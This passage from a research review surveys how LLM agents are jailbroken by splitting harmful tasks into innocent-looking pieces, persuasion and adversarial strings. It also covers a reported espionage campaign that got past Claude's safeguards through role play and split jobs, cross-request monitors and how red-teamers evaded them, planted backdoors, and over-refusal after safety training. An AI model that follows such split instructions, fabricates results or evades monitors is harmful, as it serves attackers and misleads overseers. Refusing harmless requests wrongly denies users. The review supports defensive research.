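Compliance can be separated from competence in these data because no agent both refused part of a task and completed it. Compliance is the share of split tasks with no refusal, and competence is the success rate on those tasks.

| Agent | Compliance on split tasks | Competence on split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 98% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 73% |
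| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 50% |

Once the tasks were split, the agents' compliance varied by 15 points and their competence by 40, so they differed mainly in whether they could finish. Refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of the failures. The rest were execution errors, such as sending a malformed command to a database, losing a value found in an earlier subtask, or forging a record that was obviously fake. No single cause dominated. In 57% of its failures, GPT-5 mini made its first mistake in the last third of the sequence.

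Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It completed none of them, though it never refused. An attacker with only a weak model that doesn't refuse therefore can't give it the whole task, and has a reason to seek help from a stronger one. But the researchers didn't give this model the split tasks, so we don't know whether it could have completed them in small pieces.

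Qwen's results suggest that splitting makes tasks easier. Of the tasks it did not refuse, Qwen completed about 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were split. An attacker who splits a task does the planning for the agent, which a weak agent may need more than a strong one. The agent only has to be good at the pieces, so the attack depends less on its skill at long tasks than it might seem.

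### Two stronger models that did worse

Qwen, with only 3.3 billion parameters active at a time, had the lowest success rate, which fits the idea that capability helps the attacker. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test, completed far fewer split attacks than GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Greater caution explains only a small part of this. If Opus had complied as often as Haiku, with its competence unchanged, it would have completed about 47% of the tasks instead of 43%, which accounts for around 4 of the 25 points between them. For Sol and GPT-5 mini, caution accounts for about 6 of the 20 points. The rest comes from tasks that the stronger models neither openly refused nor finished.

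Kothamasu and colleagues blame overthinking, which they noticed when they read the agents' work. They don't say how many failures it caused, and it is not one of the eight causes in their classification. They also didn't rerun the two models with less reasoning, which would be the obvious test.

Some of the failures could have been caution. The study counts a refusal only when an agent says it won't continue, and attributes every other failure to a lack of capability. An agent that became suspicious and quietly did a safer version of the job would therefore count as incapable. The agents had reason to be suspicious because material from earlier subtasks remained in the workplace's files. A careful agent that read those files might work out part of the overall task, which clearing the conversation was meant to hide. Another possible explanation for the failures is that newer models worked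 less well with OpenHands, the software that all seven agents ran on.

The researchers ran Sol, Opus, GPT-5 and GLM-5.3 only once each to save money, but a single run is enough to show that Opus did worse than Haiku on these subtasks. With 253 tasks, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 4 points, so gaps of 20 and 25 points are very unlikely to be chance. The three agents that ran three times also gave fairly stable results, with standard deviations between 1.8 and 3.8 points. A single run can't show why Opus did worse, and more runs would not help if the cause were a software problem that affected every run. All the runs also used the same GPT-4o subtasks, and a better attacker might have written instructions that suited the stronger models.

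These aren't within-family comparisons either, because Sol and Opus 5 are newer than the small models they lost to. The test's closest match to a within-family comparison is GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which differ by only 4 points, a gap that chance could easily produce.

### What changes when the target sees the earlier steps?

To isolate the effect of separate sessions, Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the same subtasks in one prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. The harmful goals were a phishing kit and an incendiary device, and each combination was run 20 times. A run succeeded if a judging model found at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate rose from 18.7% with one prompt to 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions, and refusals' share of the failures fell in the same order. Hiding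 the earlier steps from a model therefore changes its behaviour in the attacker's favour.

However, splitting the work made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Capability also had no consistent effect. Across all three formats, GPT-5 mini built a fake login page in 81.7% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 30.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Among the Claude models, the smallest built none, and the largest, Opus 4.8, built one in five of its 60 runs (8.3%). Isak and Dressman warn that they had too few runs to rank individual models. Sol's result is hard to interpret because it also scored zero on every component of the incendiary device, including some that most other models supplied regularly. An outside filter or a technical fault may have caused these zeros, rather than the model itself refusing.

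Other benchmarks keep the conversation history throughout. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned 365 harmful tasks into sequences of about three turns. Only 30% of these sequences truly split the task, while the others kept the harmful action in one piece and disguised it. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had completed the task. Success rates rose for all six models, by 16 percentage points on average. The increases ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

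Capability predicted the attacks' success rates poorly. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 rank next to each other on a combined capability index, yet the multi-turn attacks succeeded 79% of the time against Gemini and 51% against GPT-5.2. They succeeded most often, about 89% of the time, against DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best open models at the time. Li and colleagues think OpenAI's investment in safety training explains GPT-5.2's lower rate. Of the tasks that agents neither completed nor refused, 74% failed for technical reasons, so the agents' limited competence still stopped some attacks.

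Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their own agents on this benchmark, and the order changed. Qwen, the easiest of the three to persuade and the least able to carry out the DecompBench tasks, now had the highest success rate:

| Agent | DecompBench, split | Li and colleagues' tasks, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 68.3% | 48.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 32.0% | 50.7% |

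The tasks in the second column are easier, but GPT-5 mini still refused 24.4% of them, Haiku 19.5% and Qwen 7.4%. The most compliant agent does the most harm on easy tasks that look suspicious, while the most competent agent does the most harm on hard tasks that look innocent. Whether capability appears to help the attacker can therefore depend on which tasks a researcher chooses.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Red Queen team) allows a comparison between persuasion and splitting. Its benchmark has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. In one type of attack, an attacking model tried to talk the agent into a harmful task. In another, it led the agent through a series of actions that were each harmless. The agent could see the whole conversation in both. The table gives the share of cases in which the attacker fully achieved its goal.

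| Agent | Persuasion | Chain of harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% |

The newer commercial models resisted persuasion better than GPT-4o did, and Claude resisted it far better. Only Claude did noticeably better than the rest against the chains, and it still failed in nearly three-quarters of cases. Progress in resisting persuasion has apparently carried over only weakly to split tasks, even when the model has the evidence. The comparison slightly favors the chains, because the attacker had up to 20 turns for them and only 7 for persuasion.

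Results from two simple defences confirm that the attacks work differently. A reminder in the system prompt to behave safely cut the success rate of persuasion against Claude from 27.2% to 6.9%, but cut that of the chains only from 73.3% to 57.9%. Llama Guard, a separate filter, barely affected persuasion but lowered the chains' success rate against GPT-5.1 from 94.6% to 48.6%. Many of these chains therefore contained a step that a filter could flag as suspicious, whereas most of the subtasks in DecompBench did not look suspicious.

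A target's skill can also help the defence when the target can see the history. Li and colleagues had agents explore each new tool in a safe environment, try out ways of misusing it, and write down what they learned for later use. This lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by an average of 30 percentage points. The method needed no extra training, but the agent had to be competent enough to work out how a tool could do damage.

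*OpenAgentSafety*, another collection of tasks with real tools (more than 350 of them), also reports large differences between developers, with unsafe behaviour in 49% of the risky tasks for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. However, some tasks involve hostile users and others involve honest users whose requests went wrong, so these rates measure carelessness as well as resistance to attack.

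### An espionage campaign that divided its work

The best-documented real case combined task splitting with deception. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025, disclosed in November, and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

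The attackers built a system around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into separate technical jobs and gave them to different instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate in isolation. The system tracked the whole operation, combined the results and determined the next step. Human operators chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

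But splitting the work was not enough by itself. According to Anthropic, role play was the key to getting started. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Testing stolen passwords is recognizably sensitive even without any information about the rest of the operation, and the false purpose made it seem acceptable. The operation was also eventually detected because its activity continued for so long.

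The campaign depended on Claude's ability to find weaknesses, write code to exploit them and sort through stolen data for hours at a time with little help. Most of the hacking tools were standard and freely available, so the attackers gained mainly from having a model that could operate them. In a case that Anthropic had described a few months earlier, humans directed the work much more closely. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. These mistakes held the attackers back because they had to check its results, so a more reliable model would have been more useful to them. This is one company's account of misuse of its own product, though, and it doesn't compare Claude with a weaker model on the same job.

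Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a comparison in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, using difficult exercises from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises on its own. When it passed disguised pieces to the stronger GPT-5.2, which never saw the full goal, the pair solved between 36.7% and 40.0%. However, gpt-oss-120b also had better software when it acted as coordinator, which may account for part of the gain.

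### Monitoring across requests

When the target model can't see the whole task, the company running it sometimes can. If the company keeps records of many sessions, it can look for the pieces and put them together, and good judgement can then be applied to the whole task.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced a test of defences against attackers who split up a harmful task. It uses questions that weak, obedient models can't answer and strong, safety-trained models refuse, so an attacker has a reason to split them. Monitors that checked one prompt at a time had trouble spotting the split questions, but early attempts to track a user's requests over time showed promise.

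Isak and Dressman's own defence, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components that each attack requires. After every session, a model identifies which components the user has obtained, and the system adds them to the user's checklist. It raises an alarm when the checklist covers a large enough share of any attack. Components stay on the checklist, so an attacker can't hide them among harmless requests. In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of the alarms from each were correct. However, Magnet can only recognize attacks that an expert has already broken down, and it relies on the attacker using one account.

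Brown and colleagues tried to remove that assumption. Their monitor scores every request for suspiciousness and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this stage, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

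The researchers spread attacks over several accounts, hid them in simulated traffic, and compared this monitor with a standard one that examined one session at a time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it.

| Harmless traffic for each attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
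| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters when the last steps do the most damage. These improvements are useful, but a third of the attacks still got through at the higher level of traffic. Real services have far more harmless traffic than this, and Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage narrows as traffic grows. At a false alarm rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would also block 14,700 of them.

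Six people who fully knew how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that they could scatter the pieces of one attack across different groups by changing file names and vocabulary. Brown and colleagues changed the design to make this harder, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

Spreading the work over several providers is a more basic problem, because each company sees only its own traffic. Anthropic could trace only the part of the espionage campaign that used Claude. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details or devices, which would help a company recognize one customer behind many accounts but would not show whether that customer also uses a competitor. In the attack that Jones and colleagues studied, the harmful step runs on an open model that the attacker can keep on a private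 computer. The strong model's developer receives only the innocent part of the task and cannot detect the rest by monitoring its own traffic.

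## Do larger models gain more from safety training?

Splitting up a task hides the evidence from the target, but in the other three attacks a developer can train the target to respond to what it sees. The many-shot results did not show whether larger models, which may need more of this training, also learn more from it.

Howe and colleagues ran the first large public study of how size, training and attack strength interact. They used ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of their tests were classification tasks, in which the model chooses between two labels. Both families had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two conversations was more helpful, and which was more harmless. The Pythia models also had to decide whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer.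 The chat versions of Qwen2.5 also had a writing task, in which they had to refuse harmful questions.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of the prompt. One chooses the tokens at random. GCG, the strongest, uses the target model's internal calculations to find tokens that push it towards a wrong answer. BEAST searches for such tokens without access to those calculations.

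The researchers counted only cases that a model had got right before the attack. This works well for spam, where even the smallest Pythia model was right 98% of the time, but less well for the two conversation tasks, where no model reached 75% and guessing would give about 50%. Some of the right answers on those tasks must have been lucky guesses, which are probably easy to overturn.

### Size without safety training

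The classifiers were trained on their tasks but not against attacks. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness.

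On the task with harmful questions, by contrast, the Qwen2.5 chat models became steadily more robust as they got larger. Howe and colleagues think this is because Alibaba had already given these models safety training, and larger models learn more from it. That is only a guess from one curve, since Alibaba hasn't published everything it did to train each model. To test it, the researchers had to do the safety training themselves.

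### Training against attacks, round by round

They repeated the following steps for each model:

1. Attack the model as it currently stands, and add 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool.
2. Train the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of ordinary ones and attacked ones from the pool. At most 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and ones the model finds hard.
3. Save a copy of the model, so that it can face a separate set of attacks later.

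The attacks grew stronger over the rounds, because a model that had learned to resist weak attacks would learn little more from them. Small models take less compute to train, so they got more rounds, with five for the largest and up to 60 for the smallest.

The training worked at every model size. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with more rounds. The models remained about as accurate on ordinary examples. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more compute, and they needed more compute in total.

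Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this with the same data. He registered his method in advance, then calculated how much training each of eight Pythia models needed before GCG succeeded on spam no more than 10% of the time. For a model with *N* parameters:

**examples needed ∝ *N*^(−0.42)**

**compute needed ∝ *N*^0.60**

A model ten times larger therefore needed about 38% as many examples but four times as much compute. All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model's original training had used ten times as much compute. The defence's share of that compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest he included, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

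The exponent for compute is less certain than it looks. Small models went through more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated the compute they used. The four smallest models shared one training schedule, but the estimate from them alone is so imprecise that compute might grow almost as fast as model size or not at all.

### Faster learning, or a head start?

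Larger models may need fewer examples partly because they start closer to the goal. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates from their starting points. When a large model was more robust before the training, it kept its lead but didn't extend it. The safer conclusion is that larger models reach the goal sooner, not that they gain more from each round.

Canale's second experiment also gives some support to the head-start explanation. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct several kinds of bad behaviour, this time with the same method at every size. Models of every size needed about the same compute to stop choosing false answers to tricky questions more than 10% of the time, so the large ones needed far fewer examples. But when he set the goal relative to each model's starting error rate, most of that advantage disappeared.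 To correct stated preferences such as seeking power, a model ten times larger needed about three times the compute, and the increase was steeper among the largest models. None of these tests involved an attacker.

### Meeting a new attack

Developers can't train a model against every attack, so safety training should also protect against attacks that weren't used in training. Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random strings, which are also weaker than GCG, lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple lesson about strange text at the end of a prompt, and that this lesson wasn't enough to improve large models.

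After training on attack strings at the end of the prompt, larger models did better than smaller ones when the string was inserted 90% of the way through. On spam, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. But no model of any size was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

This is the study's best evidence that size helps a model generalise from safety training, but it also shows that the benefit is narrow, because the attack at the beginning used the same method as the training attacks. A gradual conversation is much less like those attacks.

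Canale found a similar limit with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. He planted a backdoor in each of five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. Training removed the behaviour within 256 examples when it included the trigger, but failed at four of the five sizes when it didn't.

### When both sides double their compute

A defence that works today may fail against an attacker who spends more. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success against an untrained model rose smoothly with attack compute:

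***p* / (1 − *p*) = *c* · (attack compute)^*a***

Here *p* is the attack success rate, and *c* and *a* are constants for each model and task. If *a* is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds. Larger models often had a smaller *a*, so extra compute helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions. For example, BEAST gained more from extra compute against larger Pythia models on the spam task.

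They then asked how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, they drew a trend line for each model size, which corresponds to:

**attack compute needed = *k* · (defence compute)^*s***

The slope *s* is how quickly the attacker's costs rise as the developer spends more. If it is 1, the attacker's success rate stays at 2% each time both sides double their spending. In the study's main comparison, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker had the advantage.

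If the slope is 0.7, an attacker needs only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much compute when the developer doubles the defence compute. If the attacker doubles too, the attack succeeds more than 2% of the time. After ten doublings, the developer uses 1,024 times as much compute, but the attacker needs only 2^7, or 128, times as much. An attacker who has also doubled ten times has eight times the compute needed.

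The attacker's lead could still reverse, because larger models had higher lines, meaning that an attacker needed more compute to overcome the same defence compute. Suppose a developer doubles the defence compute and also switches to a larger model whose line is twice as high. The compute an attacker needs then rises by a factor of 1.6 × 2, or 3.2, so doubling the attack compute is no longer enough. Howe and colleagues think defence could win in the long run if each increase in size keeps raising the line like this. However, they have no evidence about models above 12 billion parameters, and the slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the ones used in training.

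Larger models also have an advantage partly because each step of these attacks runs the target model, and a larger model takes more compute to run. When the researchers corrected for this by measuring attack compute as a share of each model's original training compute, larger models were still usually harder to attack, but less consistently.

A developer also spends compute on the training only once, while the attacker in this calculation spends it again for every prompt. A developer with a large budget might therefore be able to accept a slope below 1. But compute rarely limits someone who manipulates a chatbot through conversation. That attacker needs time and ideas, and doesn't need more of either just because the target has more parameters.

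### People against three sizes of model

An older study is closer to real manipulation. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 Americans to try to make Anthropic's early models behave badly in open-ended conversations. The participants made 38,961 attempts, most of them one to four turns long. After each turn, they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one.

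The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions. The first was a plain language model with a short prompt that made it act as an assistant. The second had a longer prompt with examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 replies and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the scoring model providing the reward.

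Only the fourth version became harder to attack as it grew. The other three showed no trend, although the version that discarded bad replies was the hardest to attack overall, apparently because it was evasive. These trends fit Howe and colleagues' Qwen2.5 results, where size helped most reliably in models that had safety training.

The trend depends on the measure, though. It appears in the scoring model's ratings of the worst reply in each conversation, but the fourth version was trained to get high ratings from this kind of model. Participants' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings are also noisy, since reviewers of the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

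The training may also have favoured the largest model, because Anthropic paired each model with a scoring model of the same size and trained all the scorers on attacks against a 52-billion-parameter model. The third version used the same scorers and showed no trend with size, so a better scorer alone doesn't make a model harder to attack. But the smallest model in that version was already so resistant that larger ones had little room to improve.

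### From appended text to long conversations

Howe and colleagues' attacks don't test the main reason to think capable models might be easier to manipulate, which is that they are better at learning from examples and following a story. The attacks use strings of gibberish, which can work on a model without those skills. Only experiments on long manipulation can show whether the vulnerability those skills create outweighs what a larger model gains from safety training.

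Few such experiments compare models of different sizes. In the Red Queen study, the largest of three Llama models was the most vulnerable before training and the least vulnerable after it. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *MUSE*. They used an automated search to find conversations that led Llama 3 8B to give harmful answers, wrote safer replies, and trained three models on the pairs. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each multi-turn attack succeeded before and after training, as judged by GPT-4o.

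| Target | MUSE's own attack | ActorAttack | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0% → 1.5% | 14.0% → 1.0% | 11.0% → 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.5% → 5.5% | 13.0% → 4.0% | 11.0% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.5% → 47.5% | 57.0% → 14.5% | 39.0% → 16.5% |

The training made the 70B model much less vulnerable, but it still ended up slightly more vulnerable than the 8B model to all three attacks. The comparison favors the 8B model because both models were trained on the 8B model's mistakes. Qwen2.5 7B, which was also trained on those mistakes, remained much more vulnerable than the 70B model to MUSE's own attack. The 70B model may have done better than Qwen because it is larger, or because it comes from the same family as the 8B model.

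A fairer test would find attacks on each model separately. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests to get past the model's own refusals, while the defender is rewarded for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The researchers proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender will answer every prompt safely, as judged by the model that assigns the rewards.

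They trained five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and report that attack success rates fell by up to 95% across 14 safety tests, some of them multi-turn. But each round of the game is one prompt and one reply, so the guarantee doesn't cover conversations that build up over several turns. *DACE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 7B with an adaptive multi-turn attack and found that the training hardly helped. The attacker had ten strategies for each harmful request, and at least one worked on 94.9% of requests before the training and 89.9% afterwards. The share of individual strategies that worked went from 50.7% to 50.4%.

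Training on multi-turn conversations does better against the same attack. *X-Teaming* (2025) used 14,000 of these conversations and reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B to 22.6%, compared with 80.5% for a version trained only on general data. But it tested only one model size per family, as did *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five kinds of multi-turn attack. Larger models are expensive to train, and much of this research comes from groups that can't easily afford it.

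*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) has most of the right design for this question, but it tested only single-prompt attacks. The study trained small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on each model's own unsafe answers, then tested them on topics and styles of attack left out of the training. The larger models were safer before this training, but how much a model improved depended more on its family than on its size. After training on 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen2.5 72B, which is nine times larger.

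The model that became safest, Llama 3.1 70B, also became the most likely to refuse harmless requests. After training on nearly 4,000 examples, it refused more than 20% of requests that only sounded dangerous. The researchers trained both large models with bigger adjustments at each step than the small ones, which might explain some of this, but Qwen2.5 72B didn't have the problem even after 100,000 examples. If a study measured only attack success, Llama's excessive caution would look like an improvement.

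The training that models receive before release varies at least as much. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and models that different developers had built on the same base. It found that the method of safety training mattered more than size. Among models built on Qwen2.5 14B, all the same size, one developer's further training increased resistance to attack, while training to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sharply reduced it. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that in most families of open models, the larger versions were more vulnerable. Larger models may be able to learn resistance from fewer examples, but many developers evidently release them without teaching them enough resistance.

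## What happens when the attacker is a capable model too?

Most of the experiments described so far changed the target and kept the attack much the same. But an attacker can also use a language model, so each new generation of models may strengthen both sides. Panfilov and colleagues studied this on a large scale in a paper they first published in May 2025 and expanded for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

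### More than 600 attackers and targets

The expanded study tested 29 target models against a range of attacking models, in more than 600 pairs. The attackers used four conversational methods that imitate human red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only one of the four works over several turns. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful behaviours, and the attack success rate is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt worked.

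Panfilov and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, were better attackers. They also found that attacks succeeded much less often when the target's score was higher than the attacker's. An attacker's social science scores predicted its success better than its science and engineering scores.

The result about social science makes sense if these attacks depend on persuasion. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports that models planning their own attacks used flattery or built rapport in about 85% of cases and claimed an educational or research purpose in about 69%, though their instructions had already suggested most of these strategies. But models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the others, so the difference between subjects is only weak evidence about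 which skill matters.

### From test scores to an S-curve

Panfilov and colleagues turned their results into a formula that predicts the success rate from the two models' scores. It uses the logit, which converts a percentage into the logarithm of its odds:

**logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))**

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has a logit of 1.39, and 90% has a logit of 2.20. By this measure, going from 80% to 90% is almost as big a step as going from 50% to 70%. This is reasonable, because a model that already gets most questions right can improve only on the hard ones.

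The capability gap is the difference between the two logits:

**capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)**

The gap is zero when the models score equally well and negative when the target is better. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line through the results of all its attackers:

**logit(attack success rate) = *k* × capability gap + *b***

The slope *k* measures how much a more capable attacker gains against this target. The constant *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Converting the left side back into a percentage turns the straight line into an S-curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. A small change in the gap can therefore change the success rate a lot for a pair in the middle of the curve, but hardly at all for a very uneven pair.

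Suppose *k* is 2 and *b* is 1 for every target (both numbers are invented). The table shows the success rates for an attacker that scores 50% on the test and an improved one that scores 80%.

| Target's score | Attacker scoring 50% | Attacker scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 98% |
| 70% | 33% | 89% |
| 80% | 15% | 73% |
| 90% | 3% | 35% |

If the attacker stays at 50% while developers improve the target from 50% to 90%, the attacker's success rate drops from 73% to 3%. But if the attacker then improves to 80%, it succeeds 35% of the time against the best target and almost every time against the older ones. This is why Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models put existing systems at greater risk. A company that keeps an old model in service is exposed to this risk, because the model stays the same while attackers improve.

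### What the lines can't show

The target's score is constant along each line, so a line shows how much a better attacker gains but not whether the target's own capability protects it. To test that, the researchers had to compare targets with each other, which leaves a sample of 29 models rather than 600 pairs. Those models also differ in age, developer and safety training.

In the study, some early models in Meta's Llama family resisted attacks better than their scores predicted. Such a model has a low *b* in the formula, so even an equally capable attacker does badly against it. This is probably because Meta gave these models unusually strict safety training, which a test of knowledge and reasoning doesn't measure.

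Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar exception in a later Llama. They had four reasoning models attack nine target models in ten-turn conversations and counted how many of 70 harmful requests drew a reply with the highest possible harm score. The share was 32.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, 71.4% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90% for DeepSeek-V3, and only 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Is this the opposite of what Red Queen found?

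In the Red Queen study, larger targets were easier to manipulate over several turns. Panfilov and colleagues' curve seems to predict the opposite, since a larger target is more likely to outscore its attacker.

Pooling the four methods may hide a difference between them. Three of them don't build up a conversation, so if those three worked less often on larger targets but the multi-turn one worked more often, the combined success rate could still fall as targets improved. Newer experiments with multi-turn attacks alone suggest this is possible. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such attacks, using a small and a large Mistral model as attackers. Each attack could send at most 20 messages per run and had five runs per request. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which at least one run succeeded against two Llama 3 models.

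| Attack | Attacker | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Small | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| ActorAttack | Large | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| GOAT | Small | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| GOAT | Large | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| Crescendo | Small | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Crescendo | Large | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| R³ (the paper's own) | Small | 16.7% | 31.1% |

The larger Llama was easier to break in all seven rows, even though both targets faced the same attacker, which was at a greater disadvantage against the larger one. Some of the gaps are only two or three requests, and on a second, much smaller set of requests, Crescendo did slightly better against the 8B model. But Zhang and colleagues had also found that most multi-turn attacks worked better on the larger of these two models, so the difference between them is unlikely to be an accident of one test set. The size effect was weak or absent in the other families. With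 R³ and the small attacker, for example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both failed on 36.7% of the requests.

*PsychoPass* (2026) seems to give the capability-gap explanation only weak support. It used a weak attacker, Llama 3.1 8B, for all 7,525 of its Crescendo attacks. They succeeded 48% of the time against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the strongest of the four targets, and 69% of the time against another copy of the attacker. But they also succeeded 80% of the time against a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 81% of the time against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. The four targets come from four developers, so differences in safety training could explain all of this variation. The 48% success rate also suggests that an attacker can still be effective against a much stronger model.

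Another possible explanation for the conflicting results is that only some attacks exploit the target's skills. *RedTWIZ* (2025) cites earlier results for two single-prompt attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. GCG, the strongest of the gibberish attacks that Howe and colleagues used, succeeded 34.5% of the time on the smaller model and 17% on the larger. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a request in ordinary language, succeeded 18.7% of the time on the smaller model and 36% on the larger. Greater capability in the target may help only the attacks that the target has to understand. But this doesn't explain the capability gap results, because all four of Panfilov and colleagues' methods are conversational.

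Safety training is the most convincing explanation. The two Llama 3 models in Novikova and colleagues' test come from one developer and one generation, while Panfilov and colleagues compared models from several. If developers with the most capable models tend to spend the most on safety training, capable targets will look robust in a large mixed sample even if capability makes them no safer. The early Llama models fit this explanation, since they had strong safety training without high scores. It remains a guess until someone gives targets of different sizes the same safety training and attacks each with weak and strong models.

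### Can the best attacker be the easiest target?

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that the best attacker was not the hardest target, so capability alone did not decide the outcome. Three leading models each tried to persuade the other two, and themselves, to write one-sided essays against well-established facts on six topics, including evolution, vaccines and the Holocaust. The attacker got a short description of the task and had five turns. Each figure in the table is the share of 60 conversations in which the target wrote such an essay at any point.

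| Attacker | Target: Grok 4.20 | Target: Qwen3.5 397B | Target: Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

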